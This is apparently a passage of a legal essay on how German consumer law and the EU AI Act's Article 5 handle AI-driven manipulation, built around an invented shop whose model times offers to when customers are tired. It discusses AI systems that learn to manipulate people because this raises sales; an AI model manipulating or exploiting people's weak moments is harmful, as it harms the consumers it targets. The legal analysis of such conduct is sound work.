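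For many online purchases, consumers have a simpler remedy. Under sections 312g and 355 BGB, they can generally withdraw from a distance contract within 14 days without giving a reason, and since June 2026 EU law has required online sellers to provide a withdrawal function on their websites. A customer who bought something while tired can thus change her mind the next day without proving that she was influenced, though she may have to pay the return postage. This makes the gap that Ebers describes considerably less serious for ordinary goods. The gap remains for purchases the right does not cover, such as concert tickets and hotel bookings for fixed dates, and for people who never get round to returning things, whom a company that can predict who is tired can probably also identify.

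### Telling customers about the price

The law can make traders disclose what they are doing before a contract is made, instead of undoing the contract afterwards. One example is the EU's 2019 duty to tell consumers about personalized prices. Germany put this duty into the Introductory Act to the Civil Code (Article 246a, section 1), and it has applied to distance contracts since May 2022.

The notice that a price is personalized need not state what other people pay or which data produced the difference, so a customer who reads it doesn't learn whether her price is high. The duty to give this notice doesn't cover prices that change for everyone with demand.

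Ebers thinks information duties could in principle correct the imbalance that opaque systems create. A law could require traders to disclose before the contract that they use an algorithmic system, along with its main characteristics and underlying logic. He finds that existing law does this only to a very limited extent. Besides the price notice, he cites an EU regulation that requires search engines to publish the main parameters of their rankings. Traders must also describe the main characteristics of their goods and services, but these older duties are too general to make clear what they would require for an AI system. The price notice does not apply in the example, because everybody pays 80 euros.

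### Leaving it to the courts

The justice ministries' working group, the Arbeitsgruppe „Digitaler Neustart“, took a more relaxed view than Ebers in the year his article appeared. The ministers had asked it in 2017 whether algorithmic advertising and contract offers required changes in the law to protect private autonomy. The group considered legislation unnecessary as long as existing law has workable rules and courts can apply them to new facts. It argued that separate regimes for digital and analog cases would only fragment the law further, so any gaps should be filled with targeted special rules.

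The group did find some gaps. It wanted companies to disclose the main criteria behind personalized search results. It also wanted a "transparent price tag" showing that an algorithm had personalized a price, with no further details, and the EU adopted essentially this duty the following year. The group further wanted to stop private health insurers from continuously collecting health data to set premiums, and to ensure that using an algorithm to make decisions did not make it easier for companies to escape liability for discrimination. Its list of necessary changes did not include a rule against exploiting weak moments in advertising.

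The group and Ebers hold similar views on disclosure. The group acknowledged that transparency duties make people aware of a practice without preventing it, and that these duties work only if consumers care about the information and are willing to act on it. It thought that substantive duties might be necessary where people have no real choice but to accept the terms.

Thouvenin and Volz (2024), in the Swiss paper *Manipulation*, are closer to the group's general confidence, as they see hardly any cases so far in which AI systems influence people strongly enough to require new legislation. They define legally relevant manipulation as deliberately influencing a person's decision, intending her to harm herself, and they would deal with it mainly through the general clauses of Swiss personality and competition law. The influence only has to be capable of changing what someone does, which avoids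 the problem of the 300 buyers. But their definition requires intention, at least in the weaker sense of knowingly accepting the harm, so it might not cover a shop whose software has learned without instruction that late messages sell better.

One clear advantage of leaving new cases to the courts is that judges can respond to unfairness that no legislature has described, as the labor court's decisions show. But the cleaner knew who had come to her home and what he wanted her to sign. A customer who doesn't know that a shop deliberately timed its offer has no reason to sue, and courts can't develop a rule without a case.

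Meier finds further weaknesses in controlling manipulation after the fact. The people affected differ from one another, judges lack the necessary knowledge, and their ability to learn is limited. He therefore also examines preventive measures, including certification, a digital tax and, as a future possibility, a ban on microtargeting.

Kaden makes a narrower proposal, that advertisers who exploit a significant lapse in a customer's rationality should have to grant her a contractual right of withdrawal. He starts from the case law on calculation errors, under which a party who notices that the other has badly miscalculated may have to point this out. He considers making advertisers warn the customer about her lapse in the same way, but sees practical difficulties, insufficient protection and a lack of evidence that such warnings work. A right of withdrawal would extend the protection of the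 14-day rule to contracts that now fall outside it, but the customer would first have to show that the advertiser had exploited her.

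## Ebers on the AI Act's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI outright since February 2, 2025, including two kinds of manipulation. Public authorities enforce the ban, so a customer doesn't have to discover that a shop targeted her and then sue, as she would under contract law. Ebers has written about the Act since before the Commission drafted it, and he has criticized it for regulating both too little and too much.

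### What Ebers wanted from an AI law

In *Regulating AI and Robotics*, Ebers (2019) listed manipulation among the possible results of algorithmic decisions, along with bias, censorship and discrimination. But he advised against "rash solutions" and wanted a more precise inventory of the legal and ethical problems first, so that regulation could rest on evidence.

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper that considered binding requirements for "high-risk" AI. An application would normally count as high-risk only if both its sector and its intended use involved significant risks. The sectors were health, transport, energy and parts of the public sector, which left out shops. The White Paper allowed for exceptions, including "specific applications affecting consumer rights", but did not identify them. Ebers and Navas found these criteria very vague and wanted the debate to begin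 with the gaps in consumer law and related fields.

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Six months later, Ebers and four other members of RAILS assessed the proposal in *The European Commission’s Proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* (Ebers, Hoch and colleagues, 2021). They supported banning especially intrusive AI but saw many loopholes. The proposal did not define "subliminal technique", although many ordinary design features influence users without their noticing. They also read the ban on such techniques as covering only practices directly intended to harm people, most of which were probably crimes already.

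The proposed ban did not cover nudging people into commercial services they might not want. In their assessment, Ebers and his four co-authors call a general ban on such advertising techniques "overreaching" and refer to the UCPD, the directive whose gaps Ebers described in his paper the same year. This position may seem surprising given his earlier work, and it may reflect a compromise among the five. They did ask lawmakers to consider "collective harms" from manipulative AI, because private law cannot effectively identify, prove or remedy them. The invented example of the 300 buyers shows this problem on a small scale.

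Ebers's chapter *EU Consumer Law and the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), subtitled "Two Worlds Apart?", examines whether the Act sufficiently addresses consumers' interests and how it fits into existing consumer law. It covers the prohibited practices, generative AI, high-risk systems and enforcement. The abstract leaves the subtitle's question open, but the wording of Article 5 largely answers it for microtargeting.

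### From the proposal to the final text

Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that manipulate people by certain techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit certain vulnerabilities. Both bans apply to anyone who sells or uses such a system, so they bind a shop as well as its software supplier. Parliament and the Council changed almost every element of the Commission's proposal.

| Element | 2021 proposal | Final text |
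|---|---|---|
| Technique, point (a) | Subliminal | Subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive |
| Vulnerability, point (b) | A specific group's age or disability | A person's or group's age, disability or specific social or economic situation |
| Distortion of behavior | Must be the aim | May be the aim or merely the effect |
| Type of harm | Physical or psychological | Any significant harm |
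| Who suffers it | The person or someone else | The same, and under point (a) also a group |

The change in the type of harm the ban covers matters most to consumers. Under the proposal, a system that manipulated someone into spending her savings would have escaped the ban unless the loss also damaged her health. The final text covers financial harm, but only if it is significant.

### Is bad timing a forbidden technique?

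The invented shop uses a model to infer from browsing behavior when each customer is tired, so it very probably uses an AI system. A competitor that writes to everyone at eleven at night probably does not use one. Ebers and his co-authors thought the proposal's definition of AI was too broad for the high-risk rules, but they saw a case for a broad definition in Article 5, since it makes little difference to the people affected whether the system manipulating them uses machine learning or fixed rules.

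In cognitive science, a subliminal stimulus is one that people don't know they have perceived, such as an image that flashes by too quickly to notice. The shop's customer reads the message, so it is not subliminal in this sense. Bermúdez, Moradbakhti and colleagues (2023) argue in *What Is a Subliminal Technique?*, a paper funded by Huawei, that this definition is a poor basis for the law. Such stimuli have much weaker effects than people commonly assume, and they seem to trigger an action only in someone who already intends it. The definition also leaves out most of the AI-driven influence that worries people.

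Bermúdez and colleagues propose to call a technique subliminal if people are likely to remain unaware of the attempt to influence them, of how it works, or of its effect on their decisions, values or beliefs. This would include the cosmetics ads matched to personality, because a woman may recognize an ad without knowing that someone chose it for her personality. It would also include the shop's timing. But they offer the definition as a guide to ethical design and do not claim it settles what the law requires.

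The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which appeared in February 2025 and do not bind courts, describe subliminal techniques in nearly the same words, but most of their examples are things like hidden images and inaudible sounds. The shop could argue that these examples show what the Commission meant by subliminal techniques.

The shop would have more trouble with the ban on "purposefully manipulative" techniques. According to the guidelines, these typically exploit cognitive biases, psychological vulnerabilities or "situational factors" that make people easier to influence, and tiredness late in the evening is clearly a situational factor. Despite the word "purposefully", no human has to intend the manipulation. The ban can apply to a system that learned to manipulate because this improved its results, but not if the manipulation is incidental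 and the provider has taken suitable precautions. The shop could not easily call its timing incidental, because the timing raises its sales.

### Distortion and causation

The AI Act adopts the UCPD's idea of material distortion, and the guidelines require a substantial impact on behavior. The shop's timing raised the share of buyers from 2% to 3%. The authority could call that a 50% increase in sales, while the shop could reply that 99% of its customers did what they would have done anyway. The guidelines normally look at the average individual in the targeted group, which favors the shop. But they let an authority examine the effect on specific people if the manipulation is highly personalized.

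Causation is much easier to establish here than in a buyer's lawsuit. The causal link between the technique, the distorted behavior and the harm need only be plausible, and the effects need only be likely. The authority could rely on the shop's comparison between well-timed and randomly timed offers without finding out which 100 customers the timing swayed. Cohen (2023), in *Regulating Manipulative Artificial Intelligence*, expected causation to be very difficult to prove under the proposal, because it is hard to explain or foresee what a deep learning system does. The guidelines make it considerably easier, at least if the authority can get the shop's data.

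### Can many small losses be significant harm?

Harm is the hardest element to prove against the shop. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the guidelines recognize financial harm as well as physical and psychological harm. Whether harm is significant depends on its severity, cumulative effects, scale, duration and reversibility, and on how vulnerable the affected people are.

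Each of the 100 customers spent 80 euros on a product she could usually return, which is hardly significant harm. But together they spent 8,000 euros, and point (a) expressly covers significant harm to a "group of persons". Those words would add little if at least one member always had to suffer significant harm individually. The guidelines' references to scale and cumulative effects also support adding the losses together.

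Against this, the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the effects on individuals should always be material and significant. The guidelines also call for a narrow interpretation of Article 5, because it carries the Act's highest fines. On this view, scale alone is never enough. If a large platform used the same method on 10 million customers, it would gain 100,000 more sales worth 8 million euros, but no customer would lose more than 80 euros. An authority would probably apply the narrow view to the small shop. It is less clear whether it would do the same for the platform, and it would have a respectable argument from the wording that the ban applies.

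Repetition could change the result even for the small shop. Suppose it sends its 10,000 customers one such offer a week for a year, with the same effect each time. The timing then produces 5,200 extra sales, worth 416,000 euros. If these are spread evenly, each customer spends an extra 41.60 euros. But if the same 100 people give in every week, each of them spends an extra 4,160 euros, a serious loss for many households. The shop's weekly sales figures would be the same in both cases, so the authority would need individual purchase histories. The Act's recitals mention harm that accumulates over time, and a finding that a few people were buying repeatedly would probably be the best evidence against the shop.

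Whether the ban applies also depends on the product. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the prohibited practices include AI-enabled dark patterns designed to manipulate users into "substantial financial commitments". If the shop sold expensive loans, one sale could be enough for the ban to apply. *Civil Law Remedies as Tools for Regulatory Guidance and Enforcement* discusses gambling advertisements as another contentious case. The customer's decision is equally unfree in each of these cases, but the ban applies only if the consequences are bad enough, whereas Ebers was originally concerned with the decision itself.

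If the harm is significant, the shop faces a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of its worldwide turnover. If the harm is not significant, hardly anything else in the Act applies. Ebers and his co-authors had already pointed out in 2021 that a manipulative system that escapes the ban does not automatically count as high-risk. The Act does require companies to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them, but only if the system works with biometric data such as faces or voices. The recitals also classify fatigue as a physical state, so it doesn't count as an emotion.

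### Lawful persuasion and ordinary advertising

The guidelines distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion. According to DLA Piper (2025), lawful persuasion may appeal to people's emotions as well as their reason, but it must make clear what the AI system is meant to achieve and how it works. The shop explains neither. It could improve its position by adding a notice that it writes to customers when they are most likely to buy. That might still not be enough, because the ban also covers influence that people notice but cannot resist.

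Article 5 generally allows ordinary advertising. The recitals state that common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation if they comply with the applicable law. This is sensible but rather circular for microtargeting, because the applicable law includes the UCPD and the GDPR, whose limits are the reason for turning to the AI Act. BEUC's *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) also describes the AI Act's scope as limited and the UCPD as a "safety net".

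Inferring someone's mood does not by itself break the rule either. The guidelines give the example of an online music platform that detects users' moods and recommends songs to match, while avoiding too much depressing music. A company may therefore use knowledge of a person's state if it takes care not to harm them. The shop uses similar knowledge to sell more, and its software is not designed to stop when a customer has bought too much.

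### Tiredness is not on the list

Point (b) seems closer to Ebers's concern because it deals with exploiting weakness. But it covers only vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which do not include ordinary tiredness. The guidelines' examples include an algorithm that advertises predatory financial products to people in low-income postcodes. Point (b) could also cover a shop that targeted customers because they were in debt, but not one that targeted an engineer who had had a bad day. The operative text also mentions harm only to "that person or another person", which makes it harder to count small losses to many people together, although the recitals mention groups.

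Cohen objects to the idea that some groups are vulnerable while everyone else can look after themselves. On this view, machine learning is dangerous because it can find weaknesses in individuals who belong to no vulnerable group. Cohen cites a Facebook pitch document, leaked in 2017, that described how the company could infer when young Australians felt stressed or insecure. Facebook denied targeting people on that basis. Cohen also thinks the ban on subliminal techniques is aimed at the wrong thing, because a manipulator can show the message openly and hide only the intention behind it.

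This criticism was directed at the 2021 proposal, and the final text addresses part of it. The ban now includes manipulative techniques and protects individuals as well as groups, and point (a) can cover the exploitation of vulnerabilities that point (b) does not list. The engineer therefore has some protection, provided the harm is significant. Cohen also objected, following Michael Veale and Frederik Borgesius, that the harm requirement does not account for cumulative and collective harm. The final text only partly resolves this, as the uncertainty over the 8,000 euros shows.

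Other critics worry more about vagueness. Mark Leiser considers EU consumer law underused but, according to The Regulatory Review's *Protecting Consumers from the Dark*, thinks the AI Act is too uncertain to catch some AI-driven dark patterns. Zhong, O'Neill and Hoffmann also expect Article 5 to be hard to apply, because its terms are ambiguous and it doesn't specify which manipulation techniques an AI system might use.

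### Is the Act really based on risk?

In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) makes the broader argument that important parts of the Act do not follow its stated risk-based approach. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. In his view, a risk-based law should rest on evidence, weigh a system's potential harm against its benefits, and impose burdens in proportion to the actual risk.

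The Act sorts AI systems into predefined categories. It bans a list of practices without giving criteria for when a risk becomes unacceptable, and Ebers regards the categories as largely arbitrary results of political compromise. He also criticizes the sharp divide between high-risk systems and the largely unregulated systems below them. Since the Act applies alongside existing law, companies may have overlapping duties and answer to several authorities. He thinks the Commission can fix much of this through guidelines, technical standards and its powers to amend parts of the Act.

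Ebers acknowledges support for the research from CCIA Europe, a technology industry association. This support is relevant because the industry shares his complaints about compliance costs and double regulation, but it does not make his argument wrong.

This is consistent with Ebers's earlier finding that consumers were poorly protected, because he objects to both under-regulation and over-regulation. He had also asked for evidence before legislation since 2019. A law that measured risk might be stricter with the shop than Article 5 is. Risk assessments usually look at society as a whole, so a regulator would count all 8,000 euros, or all 8 million for the platform. It would also have to count the benefits, including those to customers who were glad to get the offer.

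The demand for evidence fits less well with consumer protection. If a law requires proof of harm before it applies, companies have a reason to withhold their test results. Ebers also recognizes that adding up harms and benefits across society can hide severe harm to individuals. He therefore finds a risk-based approach hard to reconcile with fundamental rights and accepts that it usually needs other rules alongside it. Consumer law could supply those rules, but only if the gaps he described in 2021 are closed.

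### The 2026 amendments and enforcement

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 but left points (a) and (b) unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The bans apply from December 2, 2026.

The new bans describe the forbidden material and don't require proof of significant harm in each case. Lawmakers could write a rule against manipulation the same way, by banning advertising that targets people because a model has inferred that they are exhausted or distressed. Nobody would then have to decide whether 8,000 euros is a significant loss. But such a ban might also stop a hotel from offering a room to a tired driver, the kind of overreach Ebers and his co-authors warned about.

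Authorities have been able to fine companies for breaches of Article 5 since August 2025. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national market surveillance authority, which can also investigate on its own initiative. No enforcement actions had emerged when the Future of Privacy Forum published the first post in its series on the prohibitions, some time after the guidelines appeared.

The Act itself gives consumers no claim for damages, but it leaves national liability law intact. Under section 823(2) BGB, someone who breaches a law intended to protect another person must compensate that person for the resulting damage. A German buyer could argue that Article 5 is such a law, but she would still have to prove that the timing made her buy.
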